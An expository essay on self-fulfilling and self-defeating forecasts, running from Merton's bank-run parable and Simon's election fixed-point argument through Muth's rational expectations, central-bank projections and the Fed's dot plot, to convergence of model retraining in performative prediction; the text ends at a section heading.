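# Rational expectations, multiple equilibria and the self-fulfilling forecasts of central banks

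## How a forecast can change its own outcome

Some forecasts change the outcomes they predict because people act on them. Economists have argued over this problem for about a century. In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern, who later helped to found game theory, held that economic forecasting could not succeed, since any forecast published with enough authority would set off activity that altered the result. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and independently Herbert Simon, answered that a forecast can in principle allow for people's reaction to it and still come true (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, *Performative Prediction*, 2023). Their answer laid the groundwork for the theory of rational expectations, which assumes that people's forecasts equal the average outcome in the economist's own model.

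Central banks, which set a country's short-term interest rates, have since put this problem to use. They publish forecasts of inflation, and sometimes of their own interest rates, partly to influence what households, firms and investors expect.

### A bank failure and a traffic jam

The best-known example of a forecast that makes itself true is a parable in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, by the sociologist Merton (1948). In 1932 the fictional Last National Bank is solvent and flourishing. A rumour spreads that it cannot pay its depositors. Some withdraw their savings, the queues alarm others, and within two days the bank really cannot pay. Merton contrasted this with Halley's comet, because predictions do not affect its orbit. In a footnote he also named the opposite case, the "suicidal prophecy", which turns out false because of how people react to it.

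Road traffic is an everyday example of that opposite kind. If a navigation service predicts that a route will be clear, drivers switch to it and fill it up. If the service predicts a jam, drivers stay away and the jam may never form.

One piece of notation covers both cases. Write f for the published forecast and y for the outcome. The *feedback function* R gives the outcome that follows each possible forecast:

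y = R(f)

Suppose that 1,600 cars an hour would use a road if no forecast were published, and that every 10 cars in a published forecast lead 6 drivers to take another route. If the published forecast is f cars an hour, the actual number is R(f) = 1,600 − 0.6f. A forecast of 1,600 is correct only if it stays unpublished. Publishing it reduces traffic to 640 cars, and publishing a corrected forecast of 640 results in 1,216. A published forecast of 1,000 results in exactly 1,000 cars, so it is self-confirming, meaning that f = R(f). The next section covers when such a forecast exists.

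Let f be the percentage of deposits that people expect others to withdraw from the bank. Suppose people withdraw 5 per cent on an ordinary day, and each 10 points of expected withdrawals lead to another 8 points of actual withdrawals, so that actual withdrawals are R(f) = 5 + 0.8f. The bank holds enough cash to pay out 30 per cent. If a rumour leads people to expect withdrawals of 50 per cent, they withdraw 45 per cent, and the bank closes.

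The slope of R measures how strongly the forecast moves the outcome. It is zero for the comet, 0.8 for the bank and −0.6 for the road. Whether a positive slope makes a forecast more accurate depends on the kind of forecast. The rumour that the bank would fail came true, but the figure of 50 per cent missed by five points. Patomäki, in *Reflexivity of Anticipations in Economics and Political Economy*, takes up a distinction that Henshel drew in 1993. A self-fulfilling tendency helps forecasts of a direction or a threshold, but has an uncertain effect on forecasts of an exact number, because the reaction can overshoot. If inflation was heading for 3 per cent, and a forecast of 4 per cent leads to wage demands and price rises that take it to 6, the forecast has the direction right but misses by two points. It would have missed by one if it had stayed private.

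Feedback also makes the usual way of judging forecasters unreliable. Merton complained that the false prophet will cite the course of events as proof of having been right all along. Perdomo (2025) formalises this complaint in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*. Forecasters usually count as well calibrated if, for example, events they give a 70 per cent chance happen 70 per cent of the time. Perdomo proves that a prediction rule which influences outcomes can pass every such test, in every subgroup, and still explain none of the variation in those outcomes. Someone who saw only the data might mistake it for an excellent predictor that had no influence on them.

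### Three routes from forecast to outcome

The simplest way a forecast can change its own outcome is for people to believe it and act on it, as Merton's depositors did. *Price as Focal Point* (2026), a paper on prediction markets, describes this process in steps. A public signal indicates that an outcome has become more or less likely, audiences read the signal as informed opinion, they change their behaviour, and this alters the odds. The paper's clearest case is the market's expectation of the next interest-rate decision by the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the central bank of the United States, because the traders who watch the signal also largely determine the outcome. That is true of bond yields, which traders set among themselves, but less true of the decision itself, which a committee makes.

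A forecast can also change its outcome when a policymaker acts on it, whatever the public thinks of it. Often this is the purpose of the forecast. As *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) observes, a doctor who predicts an illness in good time hopes to prevent it. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) gives a deliberately crude example from the Covid-19 pandemic. A government imposes social distancing if the forecast chance of many infections exceeds one half, and distancing always works. Any forecast above one half then leads to few infections, and any forecast at or below one half leads to many. No single probability can be right, but it is possible to forecast correctly that there will be many infections without distancing and few with it.

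The remaining route needs neither a believing public nor a separate policymaker, because the forecaster controls part of the outcome. A video platform that predicts a visitor will like a clip displays the clip prominently, and the visitor is then more likely to watch it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner separate two ways in which such a platform can make its predictions come out well. Let φ be the prediction model now in use, θ its replacement, and D(θ) the pattern of behaviour that results once θ is running. The error of the new model, once deployed, splits into two parts:

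Risk(θ, D(θ)) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

The term before the brackets is the new model's error on people as they now behave, and a platform lowers it by *learning* about them. The bracketed term is the change in error from changing the people, and a platform lowers it by *steering* them towards behaviour that is easier to predict. In this literature, "performative power" means how far a platform can steer its users.

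The routes can have opposite effects. In Patomäki's example, a credible institution forecasts higher inflation. Workers ask for higher wages and companies raise prices, which pushes inflation up towards the forecast, while the government and the central bank take countermeasures, which push it down. The slope of R is the net effect, and its sign can differ between occasions.

### Performative forecasts and their grades

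A *performative forecast* is one whose publication or use changes the outcome, whether towards the forecast or away from it. The definition includes use because the platform's predictions shape what its users watch, even though the users never see those predictions. Grunberg and Modigliani, by contrast, held that only public predictions can alter events.

The word reached economics through the sociology of markets. MacKenzie (2006), in *Is Economics Performative?*, studied the theory of options, which are contracts that give the right to buy or sell an asset at a price fixed in advance. Traders took paper sheets of theoretical prices on to the crowded floors of the exchanges and used them in their dealing. MacKenzie sorted such cases into three grades:

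- *Generic* performativity: people in the economy use some part of economics, such as a theory, a model or a data set.
- *Effective* performativity: that use has an effect on economic processes.
- *Barnesian* performativity, after the sociologist Barry Barnes: that use makes economic processes more like their depiction by economics.

He called the reverse of the Barnesian case, in which using a model makes the world less like it, *counterperformativity*. The feedback function R lets us define these grades for forecasts. Let y₀ be the outcome if nobody had made the forecast. A forecast f is effective if R(f) differs from y₀, and Barnesian if R(f) is closer to f than y₀ is. The rumour about the bank is Barnesian because it moved withdrawals from 5 per cent to 45, closer to the forecast of 50. The forecast of 1,600 cars is counterperformative because it moved the outcome further from 1,600.

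An outcome can move closer to a forecast without making the forecast true. Lowe (2018) makes this point in *The Significance of Self-Fulfilling Science* against MacKenzie, who readily equates his strongest grade of performativity with Merton's self-fulfilling prophecy. Lowe's example is an experiment that Marwell and Ames published in 1981. A strict theory of self-interest predicted that people would give nothing to a common fund, but most groups gave 40 to 60 per cent of what they had, and graduate students of economics gave about 20 per cent. If their training caused the gap, the theory made the students behave more as it predicted while remaining false. Some later studies suggest instead that more self-interested people choose to study economics.

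Mäki (2013), in *Performativity*, objects to using that word for the effects of economic models. The philosopher J. L. Austin coined it for utterances that are themselves the act they name, such as "I promise." An economic model affects a market only through people who learn, trust and apply it, which is ordinary cause and effect. The objection is sound, and it helps with forecasts because, if their effect is causal, one can ask what would have happened without the forecast and try to measure the difference. Central bankers do sometimes perform an act in Austin's sense, when they promise a future interest rate instead of predicting it, which is a form of forward guidance.

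### What a central bank does

A central bank's main instrument is the *policy rate*, the short-term interest rate that it sets. The Fed steers the rate at which banks lend to each other overnight, and on 16 September 2026 it raised its target range for that rate to 3.75–4.00 per cent (The Standard, *Fed policymakers forecast one more rate hike this year*, 2026). The Fed's *inflation target*, the yearly rise in prices that it aims for, is 2 per cent. Higher interest rates slow borrowing, spending and investment, which eases the pressure on prices.

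Borrowers care about the *real interest rate*, which is the nominal rate in the loan contract minus expected inflation. At a nominal rate of 4 per cent and expected inflation of 3 per cent, the real rate is 1 per cent. If people come to expect inflation of 4 per cent, the real rate falls to zero although the central bank has done nothing. Borrowing becomes cheaper in real terms, so spending rises and prices rise with it. An expectation of higher inflation thus pushes inflation up unless the central bank raises its own rate in response.

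Expected future interest rates matter as much as today's because few households or firms borrow overnight. A lender who offers a two-year loan could instead lend for one year and then lend again, so the two-year rate is close to the average of this year's short rate and the short rate lenders expect next year, usually with a premium for risk. If the policy rate is 4 per cent and lenders expect it to stay there, a two-year loan costs about 4 per cent. If they expect 6 per cent next year, the loan costs about 5 per cent today. Prices also depend on expectations, because a firm that revises its price list once a year has to guess its costs and its customers' spending for the year ahead.

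Interest rates cannot fall far below zero, because savers can switch to cash, which pays zero interest. The *effective lower bound* is the level, near zero, below which a central bank cannot usefully cut. A central bank at that bound can still lower the real rate if it persuades people that future rates will be lower, or future inflation higher, than they had thought.

A *projection* is a central bank's published forecast, conditional on an assumed path for interest rates. The Fed publishes projections four times a year. In September 2026 the median policymaker expected inflation of 3.7 per cent for 2026 and 2.3 per cent for 2027, with a return to 2 per cent only in 2029. The projections have included the *dot plot* since January 2012. Each dot on this chart shows the policy rate one policymaker expects at the end of a given year. Richter (2026), in *Fed Finally Hikes, Dot Plot Sees More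 Rate Hikes*, counted 18 dots for the end of 2026. Twelve officials expected one more quarter-point rise, four expected two, and two expected none.

If a projection states the interest-rate path it assumes, a policymaker's departure from that path doesn't prove it wrong, just as a change in distancing policy didn't prove the Covid forecast wrong once the assumed policy was stated. But beliefs can still affect the outcome. Two projections that assume the same interest rates but show different inflation could still lead to different wage claims.

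### Why central banks are the best-documented case

A central bank's forecasts can change their own outcome by all three routes. Investors and wage-setters may believe its projections, its policymakers act on their staff's forecasts, and it sets the interest rate that it predicts in its dots. It also publishes numerical forecasts on a fixed calendar and generally wants people to believe them. Bond markets react within minutes, which gives researchers a dated record of how each announcement changed expectations. A rumour about a bank leaves little such record, and a platform's record of its predictions is usually private.

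The Fed's meeting of 28 October 2026 provides an example of such a record. The Fed left its policy rate unchanged. The Business Times' *After Fed's expected hold on rates, Warsh paints sanguine picture* reported that short-term government bond yields rose slightly after the decision, then fell while the Fed's chair, Kevin Warsh, was answering questions from the press. Traders had changed their minds about the next decision, and analysts at Standard Chartered thought Warsh was leaning against further rate rises in his remarks.

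Warsh wants less forecasting. Saphir (2026), in *Fed chief Warsh skips rate-path 'dot,' launches communications review*, reported that he submitted no dot in June 2026 and opened a review of how the Fed communicates. He appears to have submitted none in September either. Hoffman (2026), in *The Fed's forecasts keep missing, so it may stop making them*, thinks he is probably right that the dot plot is more trouble than it is worth. A missed forecast is weaker evidence against a central bank than against an astronomer, because a central bank's warning will look wrong if it prompts action that averts the predicted outcome. This defence is of limited use to the Fed's policymakers, because their individual projections already assume the policy each of them thinks appropriate.

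Markets have kept reacting even though the Fed says less. Ali Hassan of Thornburg Investment Management, quoted in Mint's *Warsh is changing the Fed. Its inflation problem remains*, warned that the refusal to give guidance could be self-defeating. Warsh was counting on higher market interest rates to help restrain the economy, but that restraint eased as short-term bonds rallied.

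## When a published forecast can still be correct

Morgenstern's argument against public forecasts leads to an infinite regress. A forecaster who allows for people's reaction publishes a corrected figure, people react to the correction, and the new figure is wrong as well. On the road described earlier, where R(f) = 1,600 − 0.6f, a forecaster who published 1,216 and then used each outcome as the next forecast would publish 870, 1,078 and 953, all of which would be wrong.

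The figures do converge on 1,000, the self-confirming forecast. But if a correct forecast exists, a forecaster who knows how people will react can work it out beforehand and publish it first, without going through a series of wrong ones. Grunberg and Modigliani made this point in *Reflexive Prediction* (1965), in reply to the philosopher Roger Buck. They said he had misunderstood their theorem when he concluded in 1963 that public forecasting works whenever such a series settles down.

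### The fixed-point theorem

Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, studied the market for an ordinary commodity. Suppliers decide how much to produce based on the price they expect, so a published forecast influences the price by influencing their expectations. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, restates their result in terms of the feedback function R, which gives the outcome that follows each published forecast. A correct public forecast exists if R is continuous and bounded. "Continuous" means that a small enough change in the forecast changes the outcome only slightly. "Bounded" here means that every forecast within some range, such as 0 to 100, leads to an outcome within that range.

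A diagram shows why these conditions are enough. The forecast runs from 0 to 100 along the bottom of a square, and the outcome runs from 0 to 100 up the side. The outcome equals the forecast on the diagonal from bottom left to top right. R is a curve from the left edge to the right edge. It starts on or above the diagonal because the outcome cannot be below 0, and it ends on or below the diagonal because the outcome cannot be above 100. Because the curve is unbroken, it must meet the diagonal somewhere, and at that point f = R(f).

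In symbols, let g(f) = R(f) − f, the amount by which the outcome exceeds the forecast. Then

g(0) ≥ 0 and g(100) ≤ 0,

and because g is continuous it must equal zero somewhere in between. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends the argument to several forecasts at once. A central bank may forecast inflation, unemployment and growth together, and each published figure may affect all three outcomes. If the reactions are continuous and keep the outcomes inside the same box of possible values, at least one set of forecasts is correct in every component.

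### Simon's election

Simon applied the same theorem to election polls. Vote shares suit it because they always lie between 0 and 100 per cent. Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues, in *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions*, describe two ways voters may react to a poll: moving towards the leading party (the *bandwagon effect*) or towards the trailing one (the *underdog effect*).

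Suppose a candidate would win 52 per cent of the vote if nobody published a forecast, and that a forecast of exactly 50 would change no one's mind. With an underdog effect, each point above 50 in the published forecast might lower her result by half a point, so a forecast of f would lead to a result of R(f) = 52 − 0.5(f − 50). Publishing 52 would then lead to a result of 51, while a forecast of about 51.3 would be correct. With a bandwagon effect of the same size, publishing 52 would lead to 53, and the correct forecast would be 54.

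Now suppose the underdog effect is three times as strong, at least for forecasts near 50. Publishing 52 gives her 49 per cent, and she loses an election that she would have won. Publishing a corrected forecast of 49 gives her 53.5, and correcting it to 53.5 gives her 46.75, so each correction is further off than the one before. A forecast of 50.8 would still have come true. Buck's test would have ruled out this forecast, although the theorem covers it.

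In these examples, every correct forecast has her winning, as she would have without a forecast. Any continuous reaction that is zero at 50 allows a correct forecast in which she wins, because R is then above the diagonal at 50 and must meet it somewhere between 50 and 100. A strong bandwagon effect can add a second correct forecast in which she loses. If each point below 50 in the published forecast lowers her share by 1.5 points, a forecast of 46 also comes true.

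### When no forecast is right

The theorem can fail if the outcome has no natural limits. Suppose that workers and firms treat a published inflation forecast as a minimum and add a percentage point to it, so that R(f) = f + 1. This function is continuous, but on the diagram it runs parallel to the diagonal and never meets it. A forecast of 3 per cent results in inflation of 4 per cent, and raising the forecast to 4 results in 5. In practice a central bank would raise interest rates long before inflation reached 50 per cent, which would bend the line back towards the diagonal.

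A break in R is harder to dismiss. Suppose a government starts a job-creation programme only if forecast unemployment exceeds 6 per cent. With the programme unemployment will be 5 per cent, and without it 7 per cent:

R(f) = 7 if f ≤ 6, and R(f) = 5 if f > 6.

A forecast of 7 results in 5, while a forecast of 5 or 6 results in 7, because the programme runs only if the forecast is above 6. On the diagram, R consists of two flat lines, and the diagonal passes through the gap between them. Every published forecast misses the outcome by at least one point. Such cut-offs are common. Perdomo's example is school counsellors who offer extra help to students whose predicted chances fall below a fixed level.

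The government could restore continuity by matching the size of the programme to the forecast. If unemployment fell steadily from 7 to 5 per cent as the forecast rose from 5.5 to 6.5, a forecast of 6 would come exactly true. If the programme instead stays all-or-nothing and only the chance that it starts rises steadily over that range, a forecast of 6 equals the average outcome, but actual unemployment is always 5 or 7. Publishing one forecast for each policy, as in the Covid example, would also avoid the problem.

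### Whole votes and continuous curves

The mathematician Karl Egil Aubert objected that Simon should not have used continuous variables for an election, because a candidate can get 513 votes or 514 but nothing in between, and Brouwer's theorem does not apply to a set of separate points. Barrow (1998) defended the same objection in *In short*, a letter to a newspaper, after the reviewer Steven Durlauf wrote that it missed the point.

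The objection is correct about the theorem, but it matters very little in a case like Simon's. In a town of 1,000 voters with the milder underdog effect, each published vote above 500 costs the candidate half a vote. If half votes are rounded up, a forecast of 513 votes results in 514, and a forecast of 514 results in 513. No whole number is exactly right, but the best forecasts miss by a single vote. More generally, if one extra vote in the forecast never moves the result by more than k votes, some forecast misses by at most (k + 1)/2 votes. Separate points cause large errors only if a single step in the forecast can move the outcome a long way, as it does at the 6 per cent threshold.

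Aubert also doubted that mathematics alone could establish a fact about society, and thought Simon's proof redundant because published election forecasts had already come true. In *Karl Aubert on mathematical modelling* (1984), he complained more widely that social scientists were borrowing the prestige that mathematics had earned in physics. *Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem* (1982) makes a related criticism, that the main thing Simon has to establish is sociological. Simon replied in the same journal issue and returned to the question in *On the possibility of accurate public prediction* (1997).

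The critics are right that no theorem can show how voters behave. But Morgenstern made a general claim of impossibility, which can be refuted by showing that people can react to a forecast without falsifying it. Past successes are weaker evidence than Aubert supposed, because a poll that proved correct may have influenced nobody.

### Forecasts based on data that react

Real forecasters work from incomplete data, so their forecasts can at best be statistically correct, for example by giving the right probabilities. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, extended Grunberg and Modigliani's question to a model of an economy under uncertainty in which people trade many goods at once. He found that a statistically correct public forecast may not exist, even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

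An invented grain market shows one way this kind of failure can arise. Suppose that a dry summer means a good harvest, and that without a forecast, today's price is 12 if next summer will be dry and 10 if it will be wet. The forecaster sees only the price, infers the weather from it and publishes the result. If the forecast is for a dry summer, traders sell their stocks and the price falls to 11. If it is for a wet one, they hoard grain and the price rises to 11. The forecaster can then no longer infer the weather from the price. If the forecaster stops publishing useful forecasts, the prices return to 12 and 10 and the forecaster can infer the weather again. This can happen even if the traders' reactions have no built-in threshold, because the failure arises when the price no longer distinguishes the two summers. A forecaster who used only rainfall records would avoid the problem, since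 trading does not change the rain.

### What the forecaster has to know

Even if the theorem applies, its proof does not show how to find the correct forecast. Suppose that growers of a crop plant more when they expect a higher price, e, and that larger plantings lower the market price, which is 30 − 0.5e. Without a public forecast, they expect last year's price of 24, and the price turns out to be 18. The correct forecast is 20 if they fully believe the published figure, but 19.2 if they move their expectation only halfway from 24 towards it. A forecaster who wrongly assumes full belief will publish 20, and the price will be 19.

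Palacio-Vera objects that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster needs to know every equation of the economy, including how far people will believe the forecast, and may never find the correct forecast. This is a lot to require of one forecaster, and Muth's theory of rational expectations, covered in the next section, assumes something similar of everyone in the market. Palacio-Vera also cites Rothschild's 1964 work on a market in which producers respond to prices each season. If the public forecast is perfect and the market is stable, the price swings die down and the price settles at its equilibrium. If the forecast is imperfect, the price never reaches equilibrium.

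Palacio-Vera's own model relaxes this requirement by letting people revise their expectations after each error. In the model, "hermits" do the opposite of what they expect others to do, as drivers do when they avoid a busy road, and "trackers" do the same as others, as depositors do in a bank run. If a group of hermits corrects only part of its last error each time, its behaviour swings back and forth by less each time until it reaches an equilibrium that does not depend on the forecast. A forecaster who publishes that equilibrium will eventually be right, even if people only half believed the forecast at first. This is a looser standard than Grunberg and Modigliani's, since the forecast can be wrong for many periods before it comes true.

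Trackers have no single equilibrium. The share of people who cooperate equals the share they expect to cooperate, so any forecast comes true if they fully believe it. If they only half believe it, the public forecast can be wrong even though the forecaster privately predicts the outcome correctly. In one of Palacio-Vera's examples, a forecaster announces that seven-eighths of people will cooperate, knowing that only half that share will, and seven-sixteenths do.

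### Right on average and wrong every time

Perdomo drops the requirement that forecasts be exact, so the forecaster no longer needs to know R beforehand. The forecaster may choose at random between several numbers and has to be right only on average, both overall and within groups of similar cases and similar forecasts. Perdomo proves that a forecaster can always achieve this if the outcome stays within a bounded range, even if R has many jumps.

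The proof treats forecasting as a repeated game against an opponent who sees each forecast before choosing the outcome. Vovk and colleagues published one suitable algorithm in 2005. It records past errors and picks the next forecast so that the errors in similar cases cancel out. After many rounds, the forecaster keeps all the prediction rules used so far and selects one at random for each new case.

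At the 6 per cent threshold, a forecaster can alternate between 5.99 and 6.01. Unemployment is then 7 per cent after the lower forecast and 5 per cent after the higher one. Forecasts and outcomes both average 6 per cent, but every forecast is wrong by just over a percentage point. Perdomo's method passes only tests that vary gradually with the forecast, and such tests barely distinguish 5.99 from 6.01. Because the threshold is public policy, a critic would know to sort the forecasts at 6, and would find that the lower ones were always too low and the higher ones always too high.

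The method also needs a long record of forecasts. If forecasts only have to be right on average, Perdomo's bound on the average error after n forecasts is the range of possible outcomes divided by √n. A central bank that forecast unemployment four times a year, on a scale from 0 to 20 per cent, would need 100 forecasts, or 25 years, to bring the bound down to two percentage points. A video platform makes 100 predictions in far less time. The bound is a worst case, and a forecaster who knew something about the economy should do better.

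Perdomo measures how bad a calibrated forecast can be by its *performative risk*, the average squared error of a forecast on the outcomes it brings about. In the unemployment example, the alternating forecaster does about as well as anyone could, because every forecast misses by at least a point. Perdomo also constructs a case in which calibration leads to nearly the worst result. The forecaster publishes a probability p of an event. If p is at most 0.5, the true chance becomes p + 0.01, and if p is higher, the true chance becomes p − 0.01. No single p is correct, but an equal mix of 0.5 and a number just above it is right on average. The event then happens about half the time, and the risk is about 0.25, nearly the highest possible. A forecast of 0 or 1 would have a risk of only 0.01.

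The forecaster could not detect the mistake from the data, because the event happens half the time and a forecast of one half fits that record better than 0 or 1 would. Perdomo calls a forecast *performatively stable* if no rival is more accurate on the data that the forecast produced, and *performatively optimal* if no rival would be more accurate on the data that the rival itself would produce. In the example, the forecast of one half is stable, and the forecasts of 0 and 1 are optimal. Those two are equally accurate, but a forecast of 1 makes the event almost certain and a forecast of 0 almost rules it out. If the event is a bank failure, a forecaster who cares only about accuracy has no reason to prefer the forecast that keeps the bank open.

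## Rational expectations and how people might learn them

In Grunberg and Modigliani's theory, one forecaster works out how everyone else will react. Muth (1961), in *Rational Expectations and the Theory of Price Movements*, assumed instead that the people in a market already forecast as well as the economist who studies them. He called such expectations "rational" as a description of firms, not as advice to them.

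### A market with a production lag

Muth's example is a crop that takes a season to grow and cannot be stored. Farmers decide how much to plant before they know the price, so their output depends on the price they expect, e. Consumers then buy the whole harvest at whatever price, p, clears the market. Suppose farmers produce 2e tonnes and consumers buy 180 − p tonnes. The two amounts are equal when

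p = 180 − 2e.

This equation has the general form p = m + a·e, a feedback function with the farmers' expectation in place of a published forecast. Here m is 180 and the slope a is −2. The slope is negative because larger plantings lower the price.

Weather adds a random amount to the price, which averages zero. Rational expectations is the assumption that e equals the mean of p, given what the farmers know when they plant. Taking the mean of both sides gives e = m + a·e, so

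e = m/(1 − a) = 180/3 = 60.

Farmers who expect 60 produce 120 tonnes, and the price is 60 on average. In a year of good weather the price might be 45, which is 15 below their forecast. Rational expectations allows such errors as long as they average zero and nothing the farmers knew at planting time could have predicted them.

If the farmers do know something in advance, they use it. Suppose they learn before planting that heavy rain will add 30 tonnes to the harvest. The price is now 150 − 2e, so the rational expectation is 50. They cut their planned output from the usual 120 tonnes to 100, and the harvest comes to 130. A forecaster who ignored their reaction would add 30 tonnes to the usual 120 and predict a price of 30.

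Muth claimed that farmers' expectations match the economist's model on average, since individual mistakes largely cancel out unless they are strongly correlated. He did not claim that farmers solve equations, forecast perfectly or all agree. His main argument was that if an economist's model gave much better forecasts than the farmers' own, its owner could profit by running a farm or selling the forecasts. That opportunity disappears only when the farmers' average expectation matches the model. Sargent, an economist who helped to spread the idea, describes stock prices as one of its earliest applications. Investors search past prices for patterns and trade on what they find, which, according to the theory, leaves no profitable patterns.

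Muth argued that a public prediction in Grunberg and Modigliani's sense would have no substantial effect unless the forecaster had inside information. If farmers already expect a price of 60, they do not change their plans when a ministry forecasts 60. On this view, a central bank's projection matters only if the bank knows something the public does not, which could include its own intentions.

Muth compared rational expectations with the *cobweb* theory, in which farmers expect last season's price. After a high price they plant heavily and the price falls, so they expect high prices when prices are low. In surveys of firms, however, expected and actual changes usually had the same direction, though the expected changes were smaller. Muth showed that rational forecasts would also appear to understate changes, because actual prices include shocks that nobody could have foreseen. The surveys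 were therefore evidence against the cobweb theory, but they could not prove that firms were using all the information they had.

### What the assumption changed in economics

In the 1960s, economists usually modelled expectations as *adaptive*, meaning that people correct their forecast by a fixed share of their last error. Muth showed that the best share depends on the market. If shocks to supply are permanent, as with a new farming technique, the best share is 1/(1 − a), which is one third when a is −2. Suppose the government then starts buying the crop when it is cheap and selling it when it is expensive. Total demand now responds more strongly to the price, so a changes to, say, −0.5, and the best share rises to two thirds. An economist who used the one-third share measured in past data to predict the scheme's effects would get them wrong, because the scheme changed how farmers ought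 to forecast.

Robert Lucas made this a general objection in his 1976 paper *Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique*. According to the *Lucas critique*, a statistical relationship estimated under one policy may break down under another, because people's decisions depend on the policy they expect. In the usual example, older data showed that unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high. If a central bank tried to use this pattern by keeping inflation permanently high, workers and firms would come to expect the inflation and build it into wages and prices, and the gain in employment would disappear. Lucas wanted models in which expectations change when policy does, and rational expectations was a simple way to build them.

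Rational expectations also had the practical advantage that economists no longer needed to measure expectations, because the model implied them. *The Trouble with Rational Expectations in Heterogeneous Agent Models* (Moll, 2024) traces this advantage through the early papers. Lucas and Edward Prescott wrote in 1971 that assuming rational expectations gave them a theory of investment they could test on observable data, without stand-ins for what firms expected.

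In 1975 Thomas Sargent and Neil Wallace drew the more radical conclusion that anticipated monetary policy has no effect on output. In their model, output departs from its normal level only if prices differ from what people expected. Suppose a central bank always expands the money supply by 5 per cent in a recession. If everyone knows this rule, firms and workers raise their prices and wages by 5 per cent as soon as a recession starts, and output stays where it was. The bank could raise output by expanding more than people expected, but it cannot regularly surprise people who know how it behaves.

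Stanley Fischer, John Taylor and others replied in the late 1970s with models that kept rational expectations but dropped the assumption that wages and prices adjust at once. Suppose unions and employers sign two-year wage contracts, and a recession begins after they have signed. The central bank expands the money supply as everyone expected, but the contracts have already fixed wages for the second year. Prices rise relative to wages, so firms find it profitable to hire more people. The policy raises output even though everyone forecast rationally and anticipated it. The dispute was therefore mainly about how quickly wages and prices change. Many models that central banks use today combine rational expectations with slow-moving prices, and in those models an announcement about future interest rates can affect output now.

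### How farmers could find the right price

Muth's argument from profit gives a reason why poor forecasts should not last, but it does not explain how people arrive at good ones. DeCanio (1979), in *Rational Expectations and Learning from Experience*, found the literature "strangely vague" on this. He argued that competition will drive out farmers who forecast badly, but only if rational expectations are not too costly or difficult to reach.

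Suppose the farmers in the example do not know the equation and expect last season's price. They start by expecting 50. The price turns out to be 80, so they expect 80 and get 20, then expect 20 and get 140. Their successive expectations are 10, 20, 40 and 80 away from the rational price of 60. The farmers never learn the right price because each correction is three times as large as it should be.

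Now suppose they are more cautious, and correct their expectation by one half of the first error, one third of the second, one quarter of the third, and so on. They expect 50, and the price is 80. Half of the error of 30 is 15, so they next expect 65, and the price is 50. One third of the new error of −15 is −5, so they then expect 60. The price is 60, apart from the effect of the weather, and they have no reason to change their expectation. This rule is fairly natural, because it amounts to expecting the average of all past prices, with the first guess counted as one of them.

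A general formula shows why caution helps. Call the distance between the farmers' expectation and the rational one the gap. If they correct a share k of their latest error, then

next gap = [1 − k(1 − a)] × present gap.

Farmers who expect last season's price have k = 1, so the gap is multiplied by a every season and shrinks only if a is between −1 and 1. If farmers instead expect the average of past prices, k falls every season. For any a below 1, however negative, k eventually becomes small enough that the bracket is between 0 and 1, and the gap then shrinks. If a is above 1, the bracket is greater than 1 for every positive k, so farmers move away from the rational expectation however cautiously they learn.

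In their 2001 book *Learning and Expectations in Macroeconomics*, George Evans and Seppo Honkapohja set out a general theory of learning built around this condition. They call a rational expectations equilibrium *expectationally stable*, or E-stable, if small corrections of people's expectations towards actual outcomes lead back to it. In a market like Muth's, E-stability requires only that a is below 1. Under fairly general conditions, the same test shows whether people who keep re-estimating their forecasts from past data, as a statistician would, end up with rational expectations.

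The condition helps to show which of the correct forecasts in the previous section people could learn. In the election with a strong bandwagon effect, a forecast that the candidate would get 46 per cent came true, but the slope there was 1.5. A forecast of 47 would therefore lead to a result of 47.5, and a forecast of 45 to one of 44.5. Pollsters who started on either side of 46 and corrected their forecasts after each election would drift further away from it.

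Learning can be slow even with E-stability. If a is 0.95, the formula implies that farmers who average past prices would need a record roughly a million times as long to halve the remaining gap, because each new price is almost the same as the expectation that produced it and so adds little information.

### Retraining a prediction model

Machine-learning engineers face the same problem when they retrain a model on data that the model has influenced. In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues studied the simplest procedure, which they call *repeated risk minimization*. The engineers deploy a model, collect the resulting data, fit the best new model to them, and repeat.

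One of their examples is a bank that charges more interest to borrowers it considers likely to default, which makes them more likely to default. Suppose the bank's model is a single number, the predicted default rate for all its borrowers, and a prediction of f per cent leads to an actual rate of 4 + 0.5f per cent. The number with the smallest average squared error is the average of the new data, so each retrained model predicts the last observed default rate, just as the farmers expected last season's price. If the bank starts by predicting 4 per cent, it observes 6, so it next predicts 6, then 7, then 7.5. The predictions approach 8 per cent, where retraining changes nothing.

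Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a unique stable model if

ε < γ/β.

Here ε is the most that the data can shift for each unit of change in the model. The constant γ measures how sharply the training error rises as the model moves away from its best fit, and β measures how sensitive the slope of that error is to changes in the data and the model. For a one-number model with squared error, γ and β are both 2, so the condition becomes ε < 1. Because ε is then the absolute value of a, this is the same condition under which naive farmers converge. The bank converges because its ε is 0.5, and the farmers do not because theirs is 2. Convergence can fail if ε reaches γ/β, or if a small change in the model makes the data jump. In one of the paper's examples, the outcome is 0 if the prediction is at least one half and 1 otherwise, so retraining alternates between 1 and 0 indefinitely,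 much as the unemployment forecasts did at the 6 per cent threshold.

Engineers can also correct the model only part of the way at each round. In the one-number case, the *repeated gradient descent* that Perdomo and colleagues also analyse means correcting a fixed share of the latest error. With a slope of −2 it converges if the share is below two thirds, although ε is too large for the theorem to apply. The theorem has to be stricter because ε measures only the size of the reaction, not its direction, and with a slope of +2 the process would not converge however small the share. In *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024) let the engineers train on data from earlier rounds as well as the latest, and prove that this converges in a broader class of problems. For a one-number model, pooling all the past data equally is equivalent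 to the farmers' average of past prices.

Retraining takes infinitely many rounds to reach the stable model exactly. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that in practice engineers stop once the updates fall below some threshold. This rule can mislead them if the slope is near 1. With a slope of 0.95, a model that has just moved by one point is still 19 points from the stable one.

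### Forecasting in the laboratory

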